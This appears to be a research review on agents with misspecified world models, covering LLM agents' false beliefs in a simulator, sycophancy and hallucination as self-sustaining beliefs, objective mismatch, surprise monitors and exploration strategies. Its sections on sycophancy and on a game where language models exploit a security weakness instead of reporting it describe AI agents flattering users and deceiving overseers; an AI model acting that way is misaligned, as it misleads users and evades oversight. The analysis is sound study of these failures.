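Agent 10 believed it had learned to juggle two blocks because its program had reported ten successful cycles out of ten. It recorded the technique as dependable and built a monument to celebrate. Later, it ran 50 cycles to look for hidden problems. The program again reported that every catch had succeeded, but the whole run took 2.4 seconds, less than the time a single throw needs to go up and come down (about 2.6 seconds). The agent realised that it had mostly been grabbing the blocks again just after letting go. It added a longer wait, completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds, and rewrote its notes.

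The success count alone would not have revealed this error, because the program counted a false catch as a success. Agent 10 found it by comparing the result with the time a throw takes.

Agent 1 ran a test that could have disproved its explanation of the high throws. It suspected that a thrown block inherits some of the agent's upward speed. If so, a block thrown while the agent was falling should not go as high as one thrown from the ground, even though the agent would release it from higher up. The block thrown during the fall reached a height of 16.3, compared with 19.6 from the ground. In the simulator's code, thrown objects do inherit part of the agent's velocity.

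Language-model agents can therefore design good tests of their own beliefs, but these agents didn't always do so. One agent compared measurements that weren't comparable and concluded that a ring flew further than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation has no aerodynamics.

Cloos and colleagues suggest that agents could share their notes, since different agents recorded different false beliefs. Sharing could expose a mistake that one agent made by chance. It would help less with a mistake that came from the model's weights, because other agents running on the same model would probably make it too.

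### Sycophancy as a self-sustaining belief

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that several well-known faults of language models are Berk-Nash equilibria, in which an agent's actions produce data that support the beliefs that led to those actions. One such fault is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong.

In the paper's model, a user states a false belief, and the agent either agrees or corrects it. The user rewards agreement with probability p<sub>S</sub> and correction with probability p<sub>H</sub>. The agent, however, assumes that these probabilities add up to 1. If it thinks agreement earns a reward with probability θ, it must also think correction earns one with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent a user who usually rewards both.

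If the agent agrees in a share s of all rounds, the value of θ that best fits its data is

θ = s p<sub>S</sub> + (1 − s)(1 − p<sub>H</sub>).

Suppose a language-model agent can either agree with a user or correct them. The agent assumes that if the user rewards agreement with probability θ, they reward correction with probability 1 − θ, so it prefers to agree if its estimate of θ is above 0.5. The user actually rewards 60% of agreements and 90% of corrections. An agent that always agrees estimates θ at 0.6, infers that correction would be rewarded only 40% of the time, and continues to agree. An agent that always corrects estimates θ at 0.1 and continues to correct. The estimate exceeds 0.5 only if the agent has agreed in more than 80% of rounds, but an agent that starts that way can keep agreeing even though the user rewards correction more often.

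| Agreement earns a reward | Correction earns a reward | What the agent does in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Less than half the time | More than half the time | Corrects the user |
| More than half the time | Less than half the time | Agrees with the user |
| More than half the time | More than half the time | Can settle on either |
| Less than half the time | Less than half the time | Can keep switching |

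An agent with a correct model would correct the user whenever correction earned more than agreement. The misspecified agent is guaranteed to be honest only if agreement also fails more often than it succeeds. Xu and colleagues apply the same equations to hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, by replacing agreement with a fluent but false answer and correction with a true one.

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models, which they call six model families, though two are Qwen models and two are GPT models. In each round, a simulated user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree. They instructed the model to maximise a user satisfaction score and to learn from its ten latest results. They tried 100 combinations of the two reward probabilities, with ten runs of 50 rounds for each.

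The results broadly matched the theory. The typical rate of agreement was close to zero for all six models when only correction usually earned a reward, and close to 100% when only agreement usually did. When both usually earned a reward, separate runs often ended differently. The models switched between the two most often when neither usually earned a reward.

However, the experiment doesn't show that the models had the false belief that the theory describes. An agent with no world model would produce much the same pattern if it repeated its last action after a reward and switched after a failure. If both actions earn a reward 20% of the time, it switches in 80% of rounds. If both earn one 80% of the time, it switches in only 20%, so short runs can easily end with different habits. This agent would agree somewhat more often than the models did, though, when correction was usually rewarded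 and agreement usually wasn't.

An agent that estimated the two probabilities separately could also keep choosing agreement if it rarely tried anything else. The cause would then be a lack of exploration, and its model class could be correct. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could show an agent equal numbers of results from both actions, in a setting where both usually earn a reward but correction earns more. An agent with the paper's one-number model would still prefer correction but would underestimate how often agreement succeeds, so researchers would learn more by asking for its estimates than by watching its choices.

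### Beliefs and rewards in the deception test

In strategic deception, an agent risks punishment for a large gain. Xu and colleagues make the stronger claim that safety in such cases depends on the agent's prior beliefs rather than varying continuously with the size of its rewards.

They tested this with a game in which the agent finds a security weakness. It can report the weakness and earn 10 points, or exploit it and either earn 100 points if it isn't caught or lose 100 if it is. Exploiting is better only if the risk of detection is below 45%. The same six models played 50 rounds at each of 11 levels of risk from 0% to 100%, with ten runs per level. As before, the models saw only their ten latest results.

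The researchers set the models' beliefs through their instructions. The overconfident agents had to estimate the risk at less than 10%, and their instructions added that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". They exploited the weakness almost every time, even when detection was certain. The pessimistic agents had to estimate the risk at more than 90%, and they almost never exploited the weakness, even when there was no risk. A third group had to estimate the risk from the results but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. These agents exploited the weakness less often as the risk rose, but many still did so sometimes when the risk was above 45%.

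The ten-result limit may help explain why the third group didn't stop. After an agent has reported ten weaknesses in a row, its context no longer includes any detections. It then has no evidence about the risk and may try the exploit again.

The first two results mainly show that language models follow instructions. The theory concerns an agent that cannot form the right belief whatever it sees. These models were instructed not to form it, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have learned otherwise. The results are still a useful warning that a false statement in an agent's prompt can make the agent disregard repeated failures in its own context.

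The experiment also provides no evidence about the size of rewards, because the payoffs never changed. Only the risk of detection did. In the theory itself, payoffs clearly matter. If V<sub>S</sub> is the payoff for an undetected exploit, V<sub>F</sub> the payoff for a detected one and V<sub>H</sub> the payoff for reporting, the agent exploits the weakness when it thinks the risk is below

(V<sub>S</sub> − V<sub>H</sub>) / (V<sub>S</sub> − V<sub>F</sub>).

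The table shows how this threshold moves when one payoff changes.

| Undetected exploit | Detected exploit | Report | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −100 | 10 | 45% |
| 100 | −800 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 | −100 | 80 | 10% |
| 1,000 | −100 | 10 | 90% |

Suppose the overconfident agent can estimate the risk of detection at no more than 10%, and the real risk is higher. With the original payoffs, it exploits the weakness forever. If the penalty is larger than 800, it will still try the exploit while it thinks the risk is close to zero, but repeated detections will push its estimate up to 10%, and it will then prefer to report. If an undetected exploit earns more than 1,000, even the pessimistic agent, which puts the risk at 90%, will try it.

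The conditions for sycophancy compare the reward probabilities with one half, so they also depend on rewards. Safety in both models therefore depends on both beliefs and rewards. The theory supports the narrower conclusion that making detection more likely won't deter an agent that can't believe the risk has risen. An agent whose estimate of the risk can't go above 10% will behave the same way whether the real risk is 50% or 100%, but it may respond to a larger penalty.

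## Why good performance does not reveal the bias

Engineers usually judge an agent's world model by how well the agent does its job and how well the model predicts what the agent observes. Both measures use on-policy data, which are the observations the agent collects while acting as it currently does. A wrong model can do well on this data as long as the agent avoids the situations where the model fails.

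### Different models with the same score

Suppose two world models make the same predictions for every action the agent takes in every situation it meets, but differ everywhere else. Each of the agent's observations is then equally probable under both models, so any score that compares predictions with observations will be the same for both, and Bayes' rule will never change their relative probabilities. For example, if the braking agent tests only at 10 m/s, where its straight line and the true curve both predict 10 metres, it cannot distinguish them however many tests it runs.

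The agent will usually encounter some situations where the models differ, but these may be too rare for it to notice. Suppose the car brakes from 5 m/s on one trip in 10,000 and from 10 m/s on all the others. At 5 m/s the line predicts 5 metres, while the true distance is 2.5. The slower trips raise the line's mean squared error from 1 m² to only 1.0006 m². Each slower trip provides about 3.1 nats of evidence for the curve, so the agent would need about 15,000 trips in total to reach odds of 100 to 1, even if it were already considering the curve.

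A model's score can even improve as the model gets worse. The trip to the airport takes the driver 20 minutes in quiet hours and 50 in rush hour, but she keeps one average time for both. The table shows what happens as she avoids rush hour more often.

| Trips in quiet hours | Her estimate | Typical (root-mean-square) error on her own trips | Error in rush hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
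| 90% | 23 minutes | 9 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 100% | 20 minutes | 0 minutes | 30 minutes |

### Reward and confidence

A high reward shows that the model is good enough for the agent's present task, but implies little about whether it is good enough for other tasks. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) demonstrated this in *Not All Errors Matter* with a simulated agent that had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. They gave the agent two models, each with random errors in one detail that didn't affect the task. The agent succeeded 97% of the time with either model.

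They then changed the task so that one of these details, a colour, showed which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard. With the model that made errors about the colour, the agent's success rate fell to 82%, and it sometimes walked straight into the hazard. With the other model, it still succeeded 97% of the time. The model with the colour errors had slightly lower total error, and the rewards from the original task did not reveal the problem. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) similarly argues that fitting a model too closely to on-policy data is tolerable for a single task but not when the environment changes.

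The model's uncertainty estimates don't reveal the bias either. At 10 m/s, the braking agent estimates that about 95% of its results will fall within 2 metres of its prediction, and they do. An engineer who checked the estimates against these results would find them well calibrated, but at 20 m/s the model's error is 50 times its estimated uncertainty.

### Prediction error and reward

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) questions the assumption that a more accurate model leads to better decisions. Training maximises the model's average prediction accuracy, but the planner uses the model to maximise reward. The paper calls this difference in aims "objective mismatch".

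One study trained 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a moving cart and 2,400 for a simulated running robot. When accuracy was measured on data from expert runs, more accurate models tended to earn more reward. When the data covered the whole range of possible situations, accuracy and reward had no clear relationship. As a model trained longer with on-policy data, its predictions for the rest of the range quickly got worse.

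In another test, they searched for small changes to a pole-balancing model that would lower the reward without making the model's predictions less accurate. Changing only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters, cut the reward from 176 to 98 and slightly improved accuracy on the original on-policy data. Because they searched for this model deliberately, the test shows that such models exist but not how often ordinary training produces them.

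*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys several families of remedies that researchers had developed by then. Later measurements still show a weak link between a model's overall accuracy and the agent's success. Wang, Fan and Huang compared 55 models of their grid, most of which followed the true rules with added noise. Total prediction error had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with the agent's success, compared with −0.84 for error in the details that mattered for the task. Two models whose total errors differed by 1% led to success rates of 97% and 37%.

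The size of this contrast is partly due to the experiment's design. The planner ignored the irrelevant details, so noise in them could not affect its choices, and the researchers decided how much of that noise to add. Among the seven trained neural networks, neither measure reliably predicted success. The planner succeeded only 4% of the time when using the network with the smallest error in the relevant details.

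In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) tested three trained versions of LeWorldModel, a model that plans a route between two rooms joined by a door. The versions with smaller one-step prediction errors did better when the goal was 25 frames ahead. When it was 100 frames ahead, the least accurate version reached 80% of the goals, while the other two reached 14% and 26%. The two more accurate versions also ended up further from the goal, on average, than an agent that moved at random. Singh tested only one task, and every figure comes from a single random seed, so the pattern may not hold generally.

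Realistic-looking predictions are even weaker evidence. *MiraBench* (2026) had people rate 210 videos generated by a robot's world model. They rated the motion good or excellent in 60% of the videos, but gave only 21% such a high rating for making sense overall. In some videos, the robot moved smoothly without reaching towards its target. *World-in-World* (2025) likewise found that visual quality alone didn't guarantee success when agents used world models to act.

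### Predicted and achieved return

A more demanding check compares the total reward the model predicts for the agent's plans with the reward the agent receives. Planners tend to pick plans whose reward the model overestimates, so a large shortfall would suggest that the planner is exploiting the model's errors.

Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, made this comparison for a planner that improves a few candidate plans by following the gradient of their predicted reward. They trained it with three random seeds on Acrobot Swingup, where the agent has to swing a two-part arm upright, and ran ten test episodes for each seed. The differences were "quite small", which they said may mean that the agent is not exploiting its model. They suggested that planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step helped.

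This is good evidence that the model didn't greatly overestimate the value of the plans the agent chose on this task. Spieler and Behnke acknowledge that models of other environments may be less accurate, and cite work showing that TD-MPC2, one of the systems they build on, overestimates the value of its plans. Thirty episodes can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurred independently in one episode in 20 would have a 21% chance of never appearing.

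The comparison also can't show whether the agent rejected a better plan. The earlier agent that makes no effort expects a payoff of 0 and receives 0, though more effort would earn it 0.8. Dream-MPC's results are consistent with this kind of error. The version built on Dreamer, which Spieler and Behnke appear to have used for the comparison, scored an average of 147 out of 1,000 on Acrobot Swingup. Another version, which also worked from images, scored 288. The two versions differ in many ways, so this doesn't prove that the model caused the lower score, but it does show that an agent can predict its reward accurately and still get a mediocre result.

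Comparing predictions across several policies tests more of the model. *ProWorld* (2026) used a world model to predict how often robot policies would succeed and compared the predictions with real trials. Across 12 combinations of policy and task, the correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other models. A world model can therefore be useful for ranking policies and still overrate the worst ones. According to the line fitted to ProWorld's results, a policy that succeeded in 10% of real trials would have a predicted success rate of about 19%. If the model were trained without examples of failure, the prediction would be 26%.

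### Four levels of evidence

The survey by Wang and colleagues divides the evidence for a world model's safety into four levels. The table gives examples of what researchers measure at each level and what could still go wrong even if the results are good.

| Level | What researchers measure | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Accuracy, calibration, recognition of hazards | The planner relies on one of the few wrong predictions |
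| Planning | Whether the preferred plans are safe and effective in the true system | The controller carries out a sound plan too late |
| Behaviour | Completed tasks, collisions, near misses | The tests leave out a dangerous situation |
| Operation | Time to detect a fault, recovery, effects of updates | Conditions change in a way that nobody has monitored |

For example, the driving model OccWorld has results at the first two levels. Researchers tested its predictions and planned routes, but only on recorded data. Wang and colleagues point out that these results don't establish that a car using OccWorld would drive safely.

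Good results at a later stage of the system don't prove that the earlier parts work. A safety filter that blocks dangerous actions can prevent every collision even if the world model is wrong. If someone then removes the filter or moves the model to another robot, the error may cause an accident.

Results at one level of evidence may not even carry over between settings. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) measured task success, a form of behavioural evidence, in a simulator and on a real robot, and found that success in one was only weakly associated with success in the other.

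To connect the first two levels, Wang and colleagues propose looking for decision-critical errors, which change a safety-relevant decision such as which plans are acceptable or which is safest. At 20 m/s, the braking agent predicts a stopping distance of 20 metres instead of 40. This error is decision-critical if the nearest obstacle is 30 metres away, but not if it is 60 metres away, because the car would then stop in time either way. But to apply this test, engineers need a better model to compare with the agent's.

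### Four tests at a different speed

The simplest way to look for such errors is to collect some observations without using the agent's model to choose them. Some exploration rules do this automatically, but an engineer can also do it by hand. The engineer then checks whether the results match the model's predictions.

Suppose an engineer has the braking agent run four tests at 5 m/s. The average stopping distance is 2.5 metres, but the model predicts 5.0 metres. Noise of 1 metre per test gives the average a standard error of 0.5 metres, and uncertainty in the model's slope gives the prediction a standard error of 0.1 metres. The combined standard error is √(0.5² + 0.1²) = 0.51 metres, so the average is 4.9 standard errors from the prediction.

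If the engineer rejects the model whenever the difference exceeds three standard errors, a correct model will fail about one check in 370. The table shows how likely the check is to expose the braking agent's wrong model.

| Tests at 5 m/s | Average difference in standard errors | Chance of rejecting the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 30% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 69% |
| 4 | 4.9 | 97% |

At 10 m/s, the chance stays at one in 370 however many tests the agent runs, because the model's prediction there is right.

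The engineer has to make this check separately because the agent only compares straight lines with each other when it updates its model. After the four tests, the agent lowers its slope from 1.0 to 0.98 and predicts that the car will need 19.6 metres to stop from 20 m/s.

### Monitors for surprise

An agent can also check its observations automatically as it works. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's world model to do this. The model predicts the agent's internal state before each observation and estimates it again afterward. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two estimates measures how surprising the observation was.

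*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* presents a method for handling sensor failures. An agent with several sensors ignores those that make the surprise unusually high. An agent with only one compares each image with the model's reconstruction and, if the two differ too much, uses the model's prediction instead. In driving simulations with glare, noise and other faults, performance stayed much steadier with this method than without it. A supplement to the paper describes a test in which a car had to make a prescribed response, such as pulling over, to an unfamiliar event. The car failed 63% of the time without the method and 8% with it.

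Rejecting surprising measurements is reasonable if the sensor is wrong and the model is right, but if the model is wrong, it keeps the agent from correcting the error. Such an agent could discard all four results at 5 m/s and keep its prediction of 5 metres. The supplement includes such a case, from a game in which harmless-looking cows attacked the player. Ignoring the most surprising views of the game still improved the agent's scores, but it didn't teach the model that the cows were dangerous.

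To find errors in a model, a monitor should record surprising results instead of discarding them, and engineers should check them with a second, independent sensor. If both sensors give the same surprising result, the model is probably wrong.

Whether a monitor detects the agent's error also depends on how it measures surprise. Suppose it measures how much a result changes the braking agent's belief about the slope. After 25 tests at 10 m/s, a single result of 2.5 metres at 5 m/s is 2.5 standard deviations from the prediction, but it changes that belief by only 0.03 nats because the earlier tests outweigh it. A monitor based on changes in belief becomes less sensitive as the agent becomes more certain, even if the agent is wrong.

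No monitor will react if the agent visits only places where its predictions are right. A long period without surprises may therefore mean either that the model is accurate or that the agent has stopped visiting places that would test the model.

### Comparison with a richer model

A failed check shows that something is wrong but not what to believe instead. To look for an answer, an engineer can fit a richer model to the same data and see whether it predicts better.

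Suppose the richer model of braking is d = av + bv², which allows for a curve. With tests only at 10 m/s, it fits exactly as well as the straight line. Common methods of choosing between models penalise extra parameters, so they would favour the line. Comparing the models is still somewhat useful. Tests at one speed can't determine both a and b, so the richer model's prediction at 20 m/s is very uncertain, which shows that the data don't settle the question.

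If the four tests at 5 m/s are included and the average stopping distances are exactly 10 metres at 10 m/s and 2.5 metres at 5 m/s, the data become about 160,000 times as probable under the best curve as under the best line. The curve then correctly predicts a stopping distance of 40 ± 4.2 metres at 20 m/s, but only because the richer model class happens to include the true relationship between speed and stopping distance. If the brakes overheated and weakened above 15 m/s, the curve would still fit every test at 5 and 10 m/s, but its prediction at 20 m/s would be wrong.

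### Where the probes don't reach

A probe reveals errors only in the region it samples, and it is least sensitive near the agent's existing data, where even a wrong model's predictions are often nearly correct. At 9 m/s, the straight line is off by only 0.9 metres, and the agent would need about 18 tests for the average difference to reach three standard errors.

Choosing probes at random keeps the model from influencing the choice, but it can easily miss rare situations. If 1% of situations are dangerous, 100 random probes have a 37% chance of missing them all. Wang, Fan and Huang trained one of their models on 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. The model's average errors were small, but it didn't learn that picking up the key leaves the agent carrying it. It therefore predicted that every plan that went through the door would fail, and the agent never reached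 the goal.

The most informative test may also be the most dangerous. In a single test at 20 m/s, the result would differ from the braking agent's prediction by about 19 standard errors. The engineer could run that test safely on an empty track. With an obstacle 30 metres ahead, the car would crash, so a careful engineer would rule the test out and the model's largest error would remain hidden.

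## Ways of exploring that allow for a wrong model

The four tests at 5 m/s exposed the braking agent's error because an engineer chose them without using the agent's model. An exploration rule could make the agent run such tests by itself. Researchers have proposed many rules, which can be separated fairly well by whether the agent still looks where its model predicts that it has nothing to learn. For the braking agent, this means whether the rule would ever lead it to test at 5 m/s.

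### Random and forced trials

The simplest method is for the agent to pick a random action in a small share of rounds and take the action its model ranks highest in the rest. Every available action then has some chance of being tried, whatever the model predicts.

Occasional random choices work well against the hot stove effect. The agent that tried option B once, had a bad result and switched to option A for good would try B about once in 40 rounds if it picked at random in one round in 20. In such cases, the first payoff from B averaged −1.28, and two more payoffs averaging 1 would raise the agent's estimate above 0, so it typically returns to B after about 80 rounds. From then on, its random trials of A reduce its reward by only 2.5%.

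Forced trials help less when the model class is wrong, because the agent interprets the new results with the same model. Fudenberg and colleagues' agent underestimates how much effort matters, blames its failures on a lack of skill, and so makes no effort. It would prefer an effort of 2 to none only if its estimate of its skill, ψ, rose above −1/6. If a designer forces it to make an effort of 2 in some rounds, the best-fitting ψ exceeds −1/6 only when more than 27% of all rounds are forced. If the forced rounds are instead spread evenly at random over the three levels of effort, just over half of all rounds must be forced. Below these thresholds, the agent keeps choosing no effort in the unforced rounds, no matter how much good evidence it collects.

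A separate record of the forced trials would reveal the mistake much sooner. In 20 trials at an effort of 2, the agent would succeed about 18 times, while its model predicts 8, a difference of more than four standard deviations. If one round in 20 is random, collecting those 20 trials would take about 1,200 rounds.

Random actions also rarely reach places that require a long sequence of specific moves. An agent choosing randomly among four moves at each step will reach a room 20 correct moves away about once in a trillion attempts.

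### Positions that good players never reach

Unverzagt (2023), in *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model*, tested added randomness on a version of MuZero that learned tic-tac-toe by playing against itself. Other researchers had recently shown that an amateur-level player could beat KataGo, a very strong Go program, by steering it into positions that never came up in its training. The same problem arises in tic-tac-toe. Perfect play ends in a draw, so an agent that makes only good moves never observes what follows a bad one and may fail to exploit an opponent's mistake.

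In each training game, Unverzagt's agent plans as usual but at first chooses its moves with extra randomness. At a random point, it switches back to normal play for the rest of the game. It learns the values of positions only from the moves after the switch. Otherwise it would learn too low a value for a good position when its own random moves led to a defeat.

Unverzagt then counted the bad decisions that the trained agents made across all possible positions. After 1,000 rounds of training, agents without the extra exploration made 340 ± 80 bad decisions on average, and agents with it made 0.8 ± 0.3 (99% confidence intervals from ten training runs). In one position, an agent trained without the extra exploration predicted a good result from a losing move. Unverzagt presents this error as a plausible cause of the bad decisions, without claiming statistical significance.

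The drawback is that the agent learns nothing about the values of positions from roughly half the moves in each game, because the switch can come at any time. The exploration also still depends partly on the agent's plan. The agent raises each move's planned probability to the power 1/T, where T is above 1, and rescales the results. With T = 2, a planned probability of one in 10,000 rises to about one in 100, but a probability of zero stays at zero.

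The neural network could represent the right values and lacked only the data to learn them, so this experiment doesn't test what happens when the model class is wrong. Tic-tac-toe also lasts at most nine moves, so a little randomness is enough to reach every position. Unverzagt doesn't show that the method works in Go or chess.

### Random experiments in simulated science

*Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, by Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, makes a stronger claim for randomness, based on a simulated community of scientists. *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022), a discussion of that preprint, stresses that scientists who choose experiments at random still build theories from the results and share them. They set their theories aside only when deciding what to test.

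*An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, 2023) describes Dubova's simulated scientists as autoencoders, neural networks that compress data and try to reconstruct it. Together they had to reconstruct a world made up of several overlapping bell-shaped distributions. Those that chose experiments at random did better than those that tried to falsify their theories, presumably because the falsifiers tested only a narrow range of conditions. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method*, Dubova found it odd that carefully motivated experiments were a worse guide to useful theories than random ones.

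Musslick and colleagues objected that much real research uses simple, interpretable statistical models and studies things more complicated than bell curves. They repeated the comparison using four established models of human thinking as the truth and a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a response, as the theory. Every strategy started from the same ten evenly spaced experiments, then chose 500 more. The table shows how the four other strategies compared with random choice on three of the tasks. In the Stroop task, a person names the colour of a word that may spell a different colour.

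| Strategy | Next experiment | Sorting objects | Choosing between gambles | Stroop task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Furthest from all earlier ones | No better | No better | About equal |
| Least confident | Where the model is least sure of the outcome | No better | No better | Worse |
| Model comparison | Where two versions of the model disagree most | Worse | No better | Worse |
| Falsification | Where a second network predicts the largest error | Worse | Better | Worse |

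Random choice was the better strategy in most cases, and Musslick and colleagues again attribute the weakness of the model-driven strategies to narrow sampling. Dubova is a co-author, so this is not a fully independent check. The score also favours random choice because it averages the error over all possible experiments, which a random sample represents well. A scientist who cares about one rare condition might rank the strategies differently.

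The novelty strategy would lead the braking agent to test at 5 m/s on its third test, after a first test at 10 m/s and a second at 0 m/s, the available speed furthest from 10. The least-confident strategy is not designed to do this, because it relies on the model's own uncertainty.

Falsification is a middle case. Its second network learns from the model's actual errors, so it can find places where the model is confident and wrong, but only if earlier errors hint at them. The ten evenly spaced experiments may have produced such errors, but a braking agent with results only from 10 m/s would have none to learn from.

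### A score with three terms

Random trials waste effort on experiments that could teach the agent little under any model. Tang and colleagues try to keep the benefits of choosing informative experiments while allowing for a wrong model. Their score, R-IDeA, multiplies three terms:

R-IDeA(x) = EIG(x) × [1 − λ D(x)/D₀] × S((|f̂(x) − g(x)| − τ)/κ).

The first term is the usual expected information gain of test x. The second term rewards representative data. D₀ is the distance between the tests the agent has run so far and the test distribution, the range of cases in which it will later have to make predictions. D(x) is that distance after adding x. If adding x makes the data more representative, D(x)/D₀ falls and the score rises. The designer sets λ, the weight of the second term.

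The third term is meant to find tests that keep errors from amplifying one another. In this term, f̂ is the agent's current model, and g is a second model that the agent trains to fit the same data while differing from f̂ by at least about τ. The function S(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) turns the gap between the two models into a number between 0 and 1. The parameter κ, which Tang and colleagues set to 1, determines how sharply that number changes with the gap.

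Suppose the braking agent has run one test at 10 m/s and can run the next at 5 or 10 m/s. It will need predictions at speeds spread evenly from 0 to 10 m/s. The expected information gain is 0.34 nats for a test at 10 m/s and 0.11 nats for one at 5 m/s. A second test at 10 m/s leaves the distance D unchanged, while a test at 5 m/s cuts it by about 40%. The first two terms then give the following scores.

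| λ | Test at 5 m/s | Test at 10 m/s | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 10 m/s |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 10 m/s |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 5 m/s |

The third term makes little difference here. If g is also a straight line through zero and τ is 0.5 metres, the two models differ by 0.5 metres at 10 m/s and 0.25 metres at 5 m/s, which gives factors of 0.50 and 0.44. The agent tests at 5 m/s only if the designer gives enough weight to representativeness.

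Because the score is a product, a test scores zero if the model predicts that it will yield no information, however representative the test is. If a robot's model predicts with certainty that a door is a wall, R-IDeA gives the robot no reason to try the door.

The experiments are small. In the first, the agent fitted a straight line to a quadratic curve using ten tests, and Tang and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs. The best straight line has a mean squared error of about 5.7, so no choice of tests could have brought the error below that. R-IDeA came closest, ahead of a version without the third term. Choosing tests only for their information gain did worse than choosing them at random. When Tang and colleagues added a cubic term to the curve, raising the lowest possible error to about 9.4, R-IDeA still beat random tests, but by less.

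R-IDeA's low error on signal sources (30 tests) and drug levels in blood (ten tests) depended on its settings. It did worse than random choice with λ = 0.25 on both the cubic curve and the drug levels, and with λ = 1 on the signal sources. The best τ was 0.5 for the quadratic curve but 10 for the drug levels. Tang and colleagues leave the choice of settings to future work. A designer could tune them on representative results, but an agent that already had plenty of those would have little need for R-IDeA.

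R-IDeA needs no more tests than the other methods, but the agent must retrain the second model at each step. R-IDeA also needs samples from the test distribution. In the simulations of signal sources and drug levels, Tang and colleagues supplied 200, drawn evenly from the whole permitted range. An agent in the open world may not know which situations it will face. If a braking agent expects speeds only up to 10 m/s, R-IDeA doesn't encourage it to test at 20 m/s.

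The argument for the third term also has a flaw. Whether errors amplify one another depends on their direction, which the agent can't observe without knowing the truth. Tang and colleagues offer a proof that the direction will be right if the current model is far enough from the best one, but there is a simple counterexample. Suppose the truth at some input is 0, the best model in the class predicts 1 and the current model predicts −10. The models are far apart, but the two errors point in opposite directions, contrary to the theorem. The term may still be useful in practice, because it sends the agent to places where a second model that fits the data nearly as well makes a different prediction.

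### Correcting the data afterwards

An agent can also choose tests as usual but give more weight to the results of tests it rarely chooses. Tang and colleagues note that this kind of reweighting has proven effective against covariate shift, but in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments it helped a simple model much more than large neural networks.

Reweighting increases the number of samples needed. For the braking agent that runs nine tenths of its tests near the top speed, the corrected estimate depends mostly on the 9% of tests below 9 m/s. By the usual measure of effective sample size, 100 such tests are equivalent to about 11 evenly spread ones.

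The method doesn't choose observations, so it can't make the agent look anywhere new. It works best with random trials. If an agent draws a tenth of its trials from the test distribution, every relevant case has a known chance of selection, and no weight can exceed 10.

### Robust and generalised Bayesian design

Statisticians have also tried to make the score itself less sensitive to a wrong model. In maximin design, for example, which Abdulsamad and colleagues used for their more cautious score, the experimenter considers a range of distributions close to the model's and picks the experiment with the best worst-case result. How much this helps depends on how closeness is defined. If it means a limited Kullback-Leibler divergence from the model, any outcome with zero probability under the model also has zero probability under every alternative.

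Generalised Bayesian inference instead changes the update, either by replacing the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss function or by giving each result less weight. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* takes this approach. Tang and colleagues also cite 2025 proposals by Alexander Forster, Antony Overstall and others, and say research on the problem is ongoing.

Giving results less weight, like assuming more noise, would make the braking agent less confident without correcting its estimate. If it gave each result a tenth of the normal weight, its prediction at 20 m/s after 25 tests would be 20 ± 1.3 metres instead of 20 ± 0.4. It would still run all 25 tests at 10 m/s. It would need ten times as many tests to reach the same stated uncertainty at 10 m/s as it would with normal weighting.

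A loss function that discounts outliers protects the agent from faulty measurements but may also discount evidence that the model is wrong. Such loss functions work better when the agent is wrong about the noise than when it is wrong about the shape of the relationship it is modeling.

### Wider model classes and rival models

A more direct remedy is to let the agent consider more than one shape for the relationship. Suppose the braking agent keeps two models, d = v and d = 0.1v², and runs the test on which they disagree most. The models agree at 10 m/s and differ most at 5 m/s, so the agent tests at 5 m/s, which ranked lower on expected information gain when the agent had only the straight-line model. If the agent starts with equal odds on the two models, about two tests at 5 m/s would typically favour the curve by more than 100 to 1.

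The agent could instead widen its model class to d = av + bv² and estimate both a and b. With 25 tests divided between 5 and 10 m/s, it would predict a stopping distance of about 40 ± 2.8 metres at 20 m/s. The straight-line model gives ± 0.4 metres after 25 tests, but that precision is false. The wider model would need about 1,200 tests to reach ± 0.4 metres.

Rival models help only where their predictions differ. The model-comparison strategy in Musslick and colleagues' simulations used two logistic regressions, one with interactions between the experimental conditions and one without. It did worse than random choice on two of the three tasks in the table. Both regressions could be wrong in the same way, and the strategy concentrated on the conditions where interactions mattered.

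A rival model with weaker assumptions would cover more cases. For example, a flexible Gaussian process's predictions are uncertain wherever the agent has no nearby tests, which would give the agent a reason to test at 5 m/s even if nobody had suggested a quadratic curve. But the designer still has to choose the kernel and keep the agent from dropping the rival for the simpler line before testing at other speeds.

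### Choosing whole training environments

An engineer who trains an agent in simulation can often vary the environment, for example by changing the layout of a building or the friction of a road. WAKER, introduced in 2023, collects more data in the environments where it estimates that the world model's error is highest. It estimates this error by training an ensemble of networks and measuring how much they disagree in each environment. Wang and colleagues use WAKER as their representative example of work on failures that begin with an agent's data.

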